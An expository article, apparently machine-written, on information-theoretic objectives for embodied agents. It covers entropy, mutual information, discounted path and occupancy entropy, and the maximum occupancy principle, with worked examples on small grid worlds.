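# Information-theoretic objectives for embodied agents: discounted entropy, mutual information and predictive information in place of expected reward

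## The sensorimotor loop, policy functionals and the measures of information

An information-theoretic objective is a quantity of information, computed from an agent's own stream of sensations and actions, that serves as the agent's goal. The agent may be a robot, a simulated creature or a program. Goals more usually come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The designer or the task determines a number, the external reward, for each state and action, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can.

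The choice of reward is obvious for some tasks and less clear for others. *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2016) gives the example of a gambler, whose reward can be the chips won or lost in a round. If the reward comes too rarely, the agent may take very long to find a good action. Even a well-chosen reward can pose an optimisation problem that no practical method solves.

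An intrinsic reward is a number that the agent computes for itself. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires that it depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, and not on hidden properties of the environment. The motive is partly biological, since organisms are not given a reward function and evolution must have produced some preferences of their own. Several measures of information could serve as intrinsic rewards. An agent could seek sensations that are hard to predict, sensations whose past is highly informative about their future, situations in which its actions have a visible effect, or observations that reveal which environment it is in. Comparing these goals with each other and with reward requires a formal model of the agent and the world, and a definition of "objective" broad enough to include them all.

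### The loop and its three mechanisms

The model is the sensorimotor loop, in which the world determines the agent's sensor readings, the agent turns those readings into actions, and the actions change the world. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) traces the idea to the "function-circle" of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll.

Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014), in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, build the loop from three mechanisms. Time runs in discrete steps. Write w for a state of the world, s for a sensor reading and a for an action. Each mechanism is a channel in the sense of information theory, that is, a rule that gives a probability distribution over outputs for every input:

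- The sensor channel β(w; s) is the probability that the sensors show s when the world is in state w. A noiseless sensor has exactly one possible reading for each state.
- The policy π(s; a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a on reading s. A policy may therefore be random.
- The world channel α(w, a; w′) is the probability that the world moves from w to w′ when the agent does a.

The probability of one step through the loop is the product of the sensor, policy and world-transition probabilities. Suppose a robot stands in front of a wall. Its sensor detects the wall with probability 0.9, its policy then chooses to turn left with probability 0.5, and the wheels carry out the turn with probability 0.8. The whole step has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36.

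The agent starts with a fixed β and α, so learning changes only its policy. This is a simplification for animals, whose bodies develop, but Montúfar and his co-authors set development aside to study learning alone.

A policy that depends only on the current sensor reading is reactive, but many agents also use memory. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, first draw the loop with a memory state between sensor and action, then drop it for simplicity. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, let the policy depend on the entire history of states and actions. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make the loop deterministic, describing agent and environment as two machines that each take the other's output as input. In all these versions, the interface consists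 of the set of possible actions and the set of possible sensor values.

### What "embodied" adds

The sensorimotor loop separates the controller (the brain or the program) from the world, which includes both the environment and the agent's body. *Quantifying Morphological Computation* (2013) gives an example in which the sensor reading can be the grid of pixels from a camera, and the action a single number that a motor controller converts into current. The motor, the leg it drives and the floor under the leg all belong to the world. The controller cannot directly observe where the body ends and the environment begins.

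An agent's body helps produce its behaviour. Montúfar and his co-authors give the example of the Passive Dynamic Walker, a mechanical pair of legs that walks down a slope with no active control. The same policy would produce different behaviour in another body, and many policies may produce exactly the same movement in a given body.

The other result matters more for the choice of objective. The controller has only its record of readings and actions, so it cannot compute a quantity that requires w, β or α. Zahedi et al. instead use δ(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next reading given the present reading and action, which the agent can estimate by counting. If it has done a on reading s twenty times and s′ followed fifteen times, its estimate is close to 3/4. Together with the policy and the frequencies of the readings, δ determines the frequency of each consecutive pair of readings, which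 is enough to compute any quantity that depends only on those pairs. When several world states produce the same reading, δ is an average over those states, and it can change with the policy even if the world channel stays the same.

An external reward is not subject to this restriction because it comes from outside the agent. In the 2016 paper by Montúfar and his colleagues, the reward is a function of the world state and the action, and the agent receives its value without needing to know the state.

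### Trajectories, occupancy and policy functionals

Start the world in some state and let the loop run. The result is a trajectory: a state, a reading, an action, a new state, and so on. Its probability is the product of the step probabilities,

P(trajectory) = Πₜ β(wₜ; sₜ) π(sₜ; aₜ) α(wₜ, aₜ; wₜ₊₁),

times the probability of the starting state if that is random. The trajectory distribution of a policy is this assignment of probabilities to whole sequences. Since β and α stay fixed, each policy has exactly one.

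A coarser summary is often enough. The occupancy measure gives the share of time that a policy spends in each pair of state and action, with later steps weighted less:

d(w, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(wₜ = w, aₜ = a).

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1, and t starts at 0. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, leave this factor out, so their measure adds up to 1/(1 − γ), and they also record the next state. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the normalised version as a stopping probability. If the run stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, d(w, a) is the probability that the agent is in state w and doing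 a when it stops. The occupancy measure does not record the order of events, so two policies can have the same measure and still produce quite different patterns of movement.

A policy functional is a rule that assigns one number to each policy by way of its trajectory distribution. The standard example is expected discounted reward,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(wₜ, aₜ) ],

where r is the reward and E the average over trajectories. The same number follows from the occupancy measure alone:

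J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(w, a) r(w, a).

Santos et al. write this formula without the constant in front and minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. Neither change affects which policy is best. Expected reward is a linear functional of the occupancy measure, because it multiplies each entry by a fixed number and adds up the results. Mean reward per step is a similar objective that drops the discount and divides the total by the number of steps.

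Many functionals have another form. A designer who wants a robot to imitate an expert can score a policy by the squared distance between its occupancy measure and the expert's. If the goal is a condition on the whole run, such as the robot eventually reaching its charger, the score can be the probability that the condition is met. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 families of objectives, including expected discounted reward. One very broad family allows any function from policies to numbers. Another allows any ranking of the policies, including rankings that no assignment of numbers can reproduce. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive families are intractable to optimise in general. Information objectives are also policy functionals, and expected reward can express only some policy functionals because it is linear.

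A definition must also specify whether the functional applies to the average over many runs or to each run separately. Suppose the imitation score compares a policy with an expert who spends half the time in each of two rooms. A policy that chooses a room by coin toss at the start and stays there forever matches the expert on average, so its squared distance is 0. In any single run, it spends all its time in one room, so the squared distance is (1 − ½)² + (0 − ½)² = ½. Santos and colleagues base their analysis on the spread of such single-run values. Expected reward avoids this issue because its functional is linear, so the average of the scores equals the score of the average.

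### Entropy and its relatives

The quantities that replace reward come from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory. They are all functions of probabilities, and their unit is the bit when logarithms are taken to base 2. The numerical examples use a lamp that is on or off with equal probability and a sensor that reports its state correctly nine times out of ten, whether the lamp is on or off.

**Entropy** measures how uncertain a random quantity Y is:

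H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

The lamp has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely outcomes have an entropy of about 3.32 bits, as Belikov notes, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once Z is known:

H(Y | Z) = −Σ p(y, z) log₂ p(y | z).

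After a look at the sensor, the odds on the lamp's state are nine to one, so 0.47 bits remain of the original 1.

**Entropy rate** extends the idea to a stream of readings S₁, S₂ and so on. It is the entropy per reading in the long run:

h = lim H(S₁, …, Sₙ)/n as n grows.

For a stationary stream, one whose statistics do not change over time, the entropy rate equals the uncertainty about the next reading when the entire past is known. Suppose the lamp keeps its state from one second to the next with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. A single observation still has 1 bit of entropy, but it adds only 0.47 bits when the previous observation is known, so the entropy rate is 0.47 bits per observation. Ten observations together have 1 + 9 × 0.47, or about 5.2, bits of entropy, compared with 10 bits for ten independent tosses of a fair coin.

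**Kullback-Leibler divergence** measures how far a distribution P is from a second distribution Q over the same outcomes:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes of P with a code designed for Q. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If P is a coin with nine-to-one odds and Q is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping the coins gives 0.74 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

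**Mutual information** is the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

The mutual information between the lamp and its sensor is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Equivalently, mutual information is the divergence of the joint distribution of Y and Z from the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is symmetric, so observing the lamp reduces uncertainty about the sensor as much as observing the sensor reduces uncertainty about the lamp. It cannot exceed the entropy of either variable.

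The value 0.53 has appeared twice because mutual information is the average divergence between an observer's probabilities before and after a sensor reading. Here every reading moves the observer from even odds to nine to one, a divergence of 0.53 bits, so the average is also 0.53 bits.

### A world with four symbols

We can compute different objectives for the same policies in a very small world. The sensor shows a symbol from 1 to 4. The world has three places, and the agent picks one at the start and never leaves it.

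In the dark room the sensor always shows 1. In the noise room it shows one of four symbols at each step, each with probability 1/4, independently of the other steps. The third place is a ring of four cells, marked 1 to 4 in clockwise order, where the sensor shows the mark of the current cell. The agent enters the ring at a random cell and can move left, move right or stay, where right is one cell clockwise. Actions have no effect in the two rooms.

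Four policies are of interest. Policy D sits in the dark room and policy N in the noise room. Policy C goes round the ring clockwise. Policy R also walks the ring, but tosses a fair coin at every step to decide between left and right. Typical records look like this:

- D: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1
- N: 3, 1, 1, 4, 2, 4, 3, 3
- C: 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2
- R: 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2

Let an external reward be 1 whenever the sensor shows symbol 1, and 0 otherwise. Policy D receives 1 at every step. Policy N receives 1 with probability 1/4 at every step, so its mean reward is 1/4. Policy C starts in each cell with probability 1/4, and moving clockwise preserves those probabilities, so its mean is also 1/4. Under policy R, cell 1 can be reached from cell 4 by a step right or from cell 2 by a step left, so its probability after a step is ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¼ = ¼, and the mean is again 1/4.

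| Policy | Mean reward per step | Expected discounted reward, γ = 0.9 | Probability that the first four readings are 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (dark room) | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| N (noise room) | 1/4 | 2.5 | 1/256 |
| C (clockwise) | 1/4 | 2.5 | 1/4 |
| R (random walk) | 1/4 | 2.5 | 1/32 |

The last column shows that the trajectory distributions of N, C and R are far apart, although all three have the same reward. No other assignment of rewards to the four symbols would separate them, because each symbol appears a quarter of the time under all three policies. A reward that also depends on the action could separate C from R, because C always steps right, while R does so only half the time.

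Of the four policies, then, a reward maximiser chooses D and stays in the dark. An agent on the ring could come close with a policy outside the list, by walking to cell 1 by the shortest route and choosing "stay" from then on. Its mean reward per step would approach 1 in the long run, the same as D's, but its discounted reward would be lower because it can take up to two steps to reach cell 1. With γ = 0.9, it collects about 9.0 on average, compared with 10 for D.

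## Discounted entropy and the different quantities that bear the name

A reward for symbol 1 keeps the agent in the dark room. An agent that sought varied experience would have a reason to leave, and entropy is the usual measure of variety. But "discounted entropy" can mean at least four different policy functionals:

- Action entropy is the discounted sum of the uncertainty about each action.
- Path entropy is the discounted sum of the uncertainty about each action and each state that follows it.
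- Occupancy entropy is the entropy of the occupancy measure, the discounted shares of time that the agent spends in each state.
- Sensation entropy is the discounted sum of the uncertainty about each new reading, given all the earlier ones.

Occupancy entropy is a single entropy taken after pooling all the time steps, whereas the others are sums of the entropies at each step.

### Action entropy and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

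Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays the agent for random actions on top of its external reward. Bolland (2026), in *Maximum Entropy RL and Policy Gradients*, uses an objective equivalent to

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(wₜ, aₜ) + λ H(A | wₜ) ) ].

Here H(A | w) is the entropy of the policy's action in state w, and λ sets how much reward one bit of entropy is worth. The agent observes the state directly.

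An agent makes a single decision in which left earns 1 and right earns 0. A reward maximiser always goes left and scores 1. With λ = 1, choosing by a fair coin scores 0.5 in expected reward plus 1 bit of entropy, or 1.5. The best policy goes left two times in three and scores 0.67 + 0.92, or about 1.58. A smaller λ brings the best policy closer to the reward maximiser's. At λ = 1/4, it goes left 16 times in 17.

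Entropy supports the main objective here. Bolland credits it with better convergence in algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. In *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Savas, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) mention another benefit from earlier work: an agent that has learned several ways to complete a task copes better when its designers later tune it to a specific situation.

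Removing the reward leaves action entropy, Σₜ γᵗ H(A | wₜ), averaged over trajectories. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses the older name "causal entropy". It measures how random each action is given what the agent had observed when it chose. In Belikov's example, a dealer turns over random cards and a robot writes down each colour. To someone who sees only the robot's notes, each entry has one bit of entropy, but the robot's causal entropy is zero because the card determines the entry.

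Action entropy also does not depend on what the actions do. In the dark room, an agent that picks left, right or stay with equal probability gets log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per step, the maximum for three actions, although nothing in the room ever changes.

### Path entropy and sensation entropy from the chain rule

Both of these quantities come from the chain rule, which splits a joint entropy into steps: H(Y, Z) = H(Y) + H(Z | Y). Applied repeatedly to a stream of readings, it gives

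H(S₀, …, Sₙ) = H(S₀) + Σ H(Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to n.

On an endless run the total can be infinite. In the noise room, for example, every reading adds another 2 bits. Savas and colleagues keep the sum finite by treating each term as a reward and discounting it. Applied to readings, their formula becomes the sensation entropy,

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ H(Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to infinity.

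Savas and colleagues can leave H(S₀) out of the sum because all their policies start from the same state. They apply the formula to the hidden states of the world, not to readings. Their agent must also collect a set amount of external reward. They want a robot on a mission among adversaries to finish its task while an outside observer learns as little as possible about where it will go next.

For path entropy, apply the chain rule to the actions and states that follow a known starting state w₀. Each action depends only on the current state, and each new state only on the current state and action. The rest of the history therefore drops out of the conditions:

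H(A₀, W₁, …, Aₙ₋₁, Wₙ | w₀) = Σ [ H(Aₜ | Wₜ) + H(Wₜ₊₁ | Wₜ, Aₜ) ], where t runs from 0 to n − 1.

Discounting each term gives the path entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, build their "maximum occupancy principle" on a version with two weights,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( u H(A | wₜ) + v H(W′ | wₜ, aₜ) ) ],

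where W′ is the next state, u is positive and v is at least zero. With u = v = 1 this is the plain discounted path entropy. With u = 1 and v = 0 only the action entropy is left.

### A path that stops at a random time

The discount keeps the sum finite, and it also makes the sum equal to the entropy of a run that ends at random. Suppose the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each reading that follows S₀, whatever the agent has done. Let T be the number of readings after S₀. Then T equals n with probability (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹ and is at least t with probability γᵗ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, the average is ten readings.

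For someone who knows S₀ and T, the uncertainty about the whole record is

H(S₁, …, S_T | S₀, T) = Σₙ P(T = n) H(S₁, …, Sₙ | S₀).

The chain rule splits each entropy on the right into one term per reading. The term for reading t appears in every run that has at least t readings, so its total weight is P(T ≥ t) = γᵗ⁻¹. Hence

H(S₁, …, S_T | S₀, T) = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ H(Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁),

which is exactly the sensation entropy. The same steps work for path entropy if each pair of action and next state takes the place of a reading.

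Conditioning on T changes the value of the entropy but not the choice of policy. The length of a record reveals T, so without the condition the entropy is larger by the entropy of T, which is about 4.7 bits at γ = 0.9 and the same for every policy.

The random stop also explains why the discount gives near variety more weight than distant variety. A bit of uncertainty about reading t counts only if the run reaches that reading. At γ = 0.9, a bit in the next reading counts in full, a bit in the tenth counts for 0.39, and a bit in the fiftieth counts for less than 0.01.

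Suppose the only way into the noise room is a corridor where the sensor always shows 1. After k silent steps the agent receives 2 bits per step, so with γ = 0.9 the discounted total for the trip is 20 × 0.9ᵏ bits. The random walk on the ring gives 1 bit per step from the start, for a discounted total of 10 bits. The agent therefore prefers the noise room if the corridor takes six steps (10.6 bits) but not if it takes seven (9.6 bits). With γ = 0.99 it would accept up to 68 silent steps. As γ approaches 1, the order in which variety arrives matters less, and for a stationary stream the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the entropy rate.

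### Occupancy entropy

The occupancy measure of the previous section comes from the same random stop, as Milosevic and Scherf describe it, but it records only where the agent is when the run ends. Its entropy is

H(d) = −Σ d(w) log₂ d(w),

and a second version uses the pairs d(w, a). For a policy that depends only on the current state, the chain rule connects the two versions:

H of d(w, a) = H of d(w) + (1 − γ) × action entropy.

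This follows because action entropy is an average over the occupancy measure, as in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019).

Maximising the entropy of states can lead to a different policy from maximising the entropy of state-action pairs. *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five states in a row and two actions, one that moves to the next state and one that returns to the first. The policy with the highest state entropy cycles through all five states in order and never returns early. This matters because the paper is about agents that first explore without any reward and later use their records to plan for any reward they are given. If that reward is for returning from the second state, the records contain no data about it. A policy that maximises the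 entropy of the pairs also tries returning early, so its records include that data.

Even then, Shannon's entropy can stay high while the probability of one pair falls almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore use Rényi entropy, a family of measures that includes Shannon's and can penalise such low probabilities more heavily. With one member of the family, the policy needs 44 samples on average to cover all ten pairs in the example.

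The discount affects occupancy entropy differently from the step-by-step sums. At γ = 0.9, a state that the agent first reaches after fifty steps can account for at most half a per cent of the occupancy measure, so it adds at most 0.04 bits, however different it is from the earlier states. Bolland objects that the objective mostly rewards exploration at the start of a run and lacks a formal justification. He proposes instead to look forward from every step and reward the agent when its future states and actions are spread evenly.

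As with the imitation score, single runs can differ from the average. For example, an agent that enters the ring at a random cell and stays there has an occupancy entropy of 2 bits over many runs but 0 bits in each run.

### Four policies under four objectives

In the four-symbol example, let policies D and N always choose "stay", and add a restless version of D that picks one of the three actions at random. For path and occupancy entropy, treat the current symbol as the state. With γ = 0.9, the values in bits are:

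| Policy | Action entropy | Path entropy (u = v = 1) | Occupancy entropy | Sensation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (dark room) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D with random actions | 15.8 | 15.8 | 0 | 0 |
| N (noise room) | 0 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| C (clockwise) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| R (random walk) | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Under N, each reading has 2 bits of entropy regardless of earlier readings, and the discount weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … sum to 10. Under R, each cell has two equally likely successors, so each reading after the first adds 1 bit before discounting. Under C, the first reading determines all the others. The occupancy entropy equals the entropy of the long-run symbol frequencies here because N, C and R all produce each symbol with probability 1/4 at every step.

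The objectives rank different behaviours first. Under action entropy, restlessness in the dark ranks first. Occupancy entropy is the same for N, C and R, and it is the only column in which the clockwise tour scores higher than sitting still. The noise room ranks first under both path entropy and sensation entropy, but restlessness in the dark ranks second under path entropy and has zero sensation entropy. No behaviour could have more sensation entropy than N, because four symbols allow at most 2 bits per reading and the noise room produces 2 bits at every step. The ring produces at most 1.58 bits per step, when the agent picks among its three actions at random.

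The agent also gets no credit for learning. All these entropies use the true probabilities under the policy, so an agent that does not yet know the order of the cells in the ring scores no more for C than one that does. An objective based on the agent's own beliefs would treat the two differently.

### Continuous sensors

The example has four symbols, but many sensors return a real number, such as a distance or a voltage. For a quantity X with probability density p, the usual substitute for entropy is differential entropy,

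h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx.

Differential entropy lacks some of the properties that make entropy a safe goal. Belikov notes that it falls to minus infinity when X is certain, and that an agent with continuous actions can raise its action entropy without limit by making larger movements. For a normal distribution, each doubling of the standard deviation adds one bit. Belikov proposes bounding the range of actions or restricting their spread.

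A bound does not remove another difficulty, which is that differential entropy depends on the description of the sensor. If Y = f(X) for a smooth function f that never sends two values to the same place, the density is divided by the local stretch |f′(x)|, and so

h(Y) = h(X) + E[ log₂ |f′(X)| ].

Changing units from metres to centimetres multiplies every reading by 100, which adds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, to its differential entropy. If all runs are equally long, every policy gains the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. The units do matter when the agent can end its run early. A distance reading that is uniform over half a metre has a differential entropy of −1 bit in metres, so every further reading lowers the total and the agent does best to stop at once. In centimetres the same reading has +5.6 bits, so the agent should carry on as long as it can.

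A nonlinear change of scale can reverse the ranking of policies even when all runs have the same length. Suppose one policy keeps the agent between 1 and 2 metres from a wall and another keeps it between 8 and 10 metres, each producing independent, uniformly distributed readings. In metres, the near policy has a differential entropy of 0 bits per reading and the far policy 1 bit. If the sensor instead reports the base-2 logarithm of the distance, the near policy has about −0.03 bits and the far policy −1.64. Replacing a linear sensor with a logarithmic one therefore changes the agent's goal, even though both sensors carry the same information.

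Rounding the readings to a finite set of values gives ordinary entropy again, but the result then depends on the choice of bins, as it did before on the choice of coordinates. Narrow bins near the wall and wide ones far away favour the near policy, as the logarithm does.

Another solution is to measure divergence from a fixed reference distribution. Kullback-Leibler divergence does not change with the coordinates, provided the reference is converted along with the readings. The designer must still choose the reference, and the choice matters even for discrete actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that an agent that minimises divergence from a uniform choice of actions scores H(A | w) minus the logarithm of the number of available actions. This removes any preference for states that offer many actions, and that preference is central to their theory.

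### Observation entropy as a stand-in for state entropy

In the table, the noise room has an occupancy entropy of 2 bits because the symbol counted as the state. If the room is the state, N has a state entropy of 0 because it never leaves the room. Designers who want a robot to explore usually care about the state of the world, but the robot has access only to its sensor readings.

*How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) describes a rescue robot that must cover unknown ground to find an injured person. The robot can make its camera images highly varied by turning the camera in every direction while staying in place.

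In a companion paper, Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, ask when observation entropy is good enough. Write H(W) for the entropy of the state frequencies, H(S) for that of the readings, and H(S | W) for the noise that the sensor adds. Their main guarantee is

H(W) ≥ H(S) − H(S | W).

The right-hand side is the mutual information between state and reading, which cannot exceed the entropy of the state. For N the guarantee is 2 − 2 = 0 bits, so the varied readings are not proof of exploration. For C it is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, the true value. High observation entropy is therefore good evidence of exploration when the sensor is reliable in the states the agent visits.

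The guarantee holds in only one direction. If a sensor always shows the same symbol, observation entropy is zero under every policy, so every policy is optimal for that objective, including one that keeps the agent still.

Zamboni and colleagues also claim that state entropy can exceed observation entropy by at most the logarithm of the largest singular value of the sensor's table of probabilities. This singular value is the largest factor by which the table can stretch a vector. The constant sensor is a counterexample. With four equally visited states, its table is a single column of four ones, whose largest singular value is 2. The claimed limit is therefore 1 bit, but the actual gap is 2 bits.

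Their experiments do not depend on that limit. In small grid worlds, they compared an agent trained on observation entropy with an ideal agent trained on the entropy of the true states, over 16 runs per setting. Both agents used the entropy of single runs. The agent trained on observations came close to the ideal agent when the sensor was mildly noisy. With a noisier sensor in the same grid, it still produced varied readings but reached much lower state entropy than the ideal agent.

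In another grid, the sensor was almost random in one region and almost exact elsewhere. Penalising ambiguous readings made the agent visit the places with reliable readings more often, which narrowed the gap. Computing the penalty requires the sensor's error probabilities, which a camera's manufacturer, for example, may be able to supply. The companion paper instead maximises the entropy of the states the agent believes it has visited. It must also add a penalty, because the agent could otherwise score well by staying uncertain about its state.

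Imperfect sensors also limit how varied an agent's paths through the world can be. Savas and colleagues prove that an agent with partial observations cannot achieve a higher maximum path entropy over the true states than one that sees everything. An agent that sees everything can randomise its actions deliberately, and it knows in which states doing so will lead to the most varied futures. It can therefore at least match the path entropy of an agent whose movements are made more erratic by sensor noise.

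## Agents that maximise the entropy of their future paths

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose the maximum occupancy principle, a theory of behaviour in which an agent's only goal is to maximise the entropy of its future paths. A path is a sequence of actions and the states that follow them, and path entropy is the discounted uncertainty about that sequence. The agent therefore tries to occupy as much of the space of possible paths as it can. It seeks food and avoids danger only because dying would end its future paths.

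### From occupancy to entropy

"Occupying" a path is only a metaphor without a measure. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues start from a single step, in which the agent does an action a and arrives in a state w′. The step has a probability p, which is the policy's probability for a times the world's probability for w′. It earns an occupancy gain C(p) that must meet four requirements:

- The gain depends only on p.
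- Improbable steps earn more than probable ones, so C falls as p rises.
- C is smooth, meaning that its slope changes without jumps.
- Gains add up over time. The average gain of a two-step path equals the average gain of its first step plus the average gain of its second.

The additivity requirement rules out most alternatives to the logarithm. For example, C(p) = 1 − p meets the other requirements but is not additive. A fair coin toss gives ½ on average, so two tosses should give 1, but each two-toss path has probability ¼ and gives only ¾. With C(p) = −log₂ p, each toss gives 1 bit and each two-toss path gives 2 bits, as required.

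The proof that only the logarithm works uses two small worlds. In the first, the same step repeats with probability 1. A two-step path then also has probability 1, so C(1) = C(1) + C(1), which means C(1) = 0. A certain step earns nothing, and since C falls as p rises, every other step earns a positive amount.

Now suppose that the agent reaches a junction with probability t and a dead end otherwise, and that the junction leads to n places with equal probability. Additivity then reduces to

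C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n).

Differentiating with respect to t and multiplying by t gives (t/n) C′(t/n) = t C′(t), so p C′(p) is the same at p = t and p = t/n. This holds for every n, and smoothness extends it to all probabilities, so p C′(p) is constant. The slope must therefore be −k/p for some positive constant k, which gives C(p) = −k log p. The average of this gain over all possible steps is k times the entropy. Discounted sums fit the same scheme if the path stops at a random time, as in the previous section.

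Because p is a product, its logarithm splits into an action part and a state part with equal weights. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then let the two weights differ. Their theorem does not cover this extension, because with unequal weights the gain no longer depends on p alone, which violates the first requirement. The difference in weights has no effect in a deterministic world, where the state part is zero, but it matters in some of their experiments, where the world is random and only the action part counts.

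"Occupancy" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. A step is rare if it is improbable from the agent's current state, whether or not the agent has taken it before. An agent that flips a light switch at random earns 1 bit per step forever, although it sees only two states. The occupancy entropy of the previous section, which pools all time steps, would give it at most 1 bit in total.

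### The value function and the optimal policy

The value V(w) of a state w is the weighted path entropy of the previous section for a run that starts in w, with weight u on action entropy and weight v on the entropy of the next state. Since the gains add up, the value of a state follows from the values of its successors. This is the Bellman equation,

V(w) = u H(A | w) + Σₐ π(w; a) [ v H(W′ | w, a) + γ Σ α(w, a; w′) V(w′) ],

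where the inner sum runs over the next states w′. The bracket is the prospect of action a, that is, the entropy of its outcome plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Write Q(w, a) for this prospect when the agent acts optimally from then on. The best policy is then

π*(w; a) = 2^(Q(w, a)/u) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σₐ 2^(Q(w, a)/u),

and the best achievable value is V*(w) = u log₂ Z(w). (The base is 2 because entropy is in bits here. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use natural logarithms.) Every available action keeps some probability, and each extra u bits of prospect doubles it. With u = v = 1, for instance, an action with two equally likely outcomes is twice as probable as one with a certain outcome, provided that the future looks the same afterwards. Only the ratio v/u affects the policy.

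The formula is circular, because Q depends on V* and V* depends on Q, but it can be solved by iteration. The agent starts with any guess for the values, such as zero everywhere, computes Q and Z from them, takes u log₂ Z as its new values and repeats. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this converges to a single solution, and that no policy does better from any state. Starting from zero, the values converge because they never fall and cannot exceed the maximum entropy per step divided by 1 − γ. Any other starting guess leads to the same limit, because its distance from that limit is multiplied by at most γ in each round. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and an agent that already knows how the world responds.

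### Why the agent avoids death

Death is an absorbing state, meaning that the agent can never leave it. In the model, a dead agent has one action, "stay", with one outcome, so the entropies of its actions and states are both zero at every step, and the value of death is exactly 0. Entropy is never negative when the actions and states are discrete, so no state can have a lower value than death, and any state with a real choice in it has a higher value. An action that leads to death forfeits all the entropy that the agent could still have produced. Food is valuable because it postpones death.

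A hungry agent has two actions. If it eats, it moves to a place where it has two harmless actions at every step forever. If it walks away, it starves. With u = 1, v = 0 and γ = 0.9, life after the meal yields 1 bit of entropy per step, or a discounted total of 10 bits. Eating therefore has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 bits, and walking away has a value of 0. The policy weights are 2⁹ = 512 and 2⁰ = 1, so the agent eats with probability 512/513, or 99.8 per cent, even though it gets no reward for food. With γ = 0.5, the discounted total is only 2 bits and the value of eating is 0.5 × 2 = 1 bit. The weights are then 2 and 1, and the agent starves one time in three.

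*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) says this goal-directed behaviour "presumably" arises because maximising longer-term path occupancy competes with acting randomly at every step. The calculation supports this explanation. Eating is nearly deterministic, so it adds almost no entropy immediately, but it leads to enough entropy later to compensate.

The agent does not avoid death at any price, however. Suppose it faces the same danger at every step, with one fatal action and a fixed number of harmless ones that leave everything as it was. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy gives:

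| Harmless actions | Value of being alive | Chance of the fatal action per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 bits | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 10.0 bits | 1 in 1,034 |
| 3 | 15.8 bits | 1 in 59,000 |

If only one action is harmless, the agent can survive forever only by repeating it, which yields no entropy. The agent instead varies its actions somewhat and accepts a short life. With a second harmless action, it can vary its actions and still survive, and the risk of death almost disappears.

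### The experiments with grid worlds

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in simulation, with u = 1 and v = 0 except when studying the state weight. They mainly compared their agent with a reward agent that received 1 for every step it stayed alive. To make the reward agent less predictable, they had it choose a random action with probability ε, which they set so that both agents lived about equally long.

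One world had four rooms of five by five cells, each with food in a corner. Away from the walls, an agent could choose among nine actions, including standing still. It could store at most 100 units of energy, used one unit per step, and died when it ran out. The reward agent also received a tiny bonus for food, and it survived as well as the entropy agent even with ε = 0.45. Over 50,000 steps, the entropy agent entered all four rooms and visited every cell unless the meals were small. The reward agent spent most of its time near one food source. An agent that moved at random died before it had seen much of the arena.

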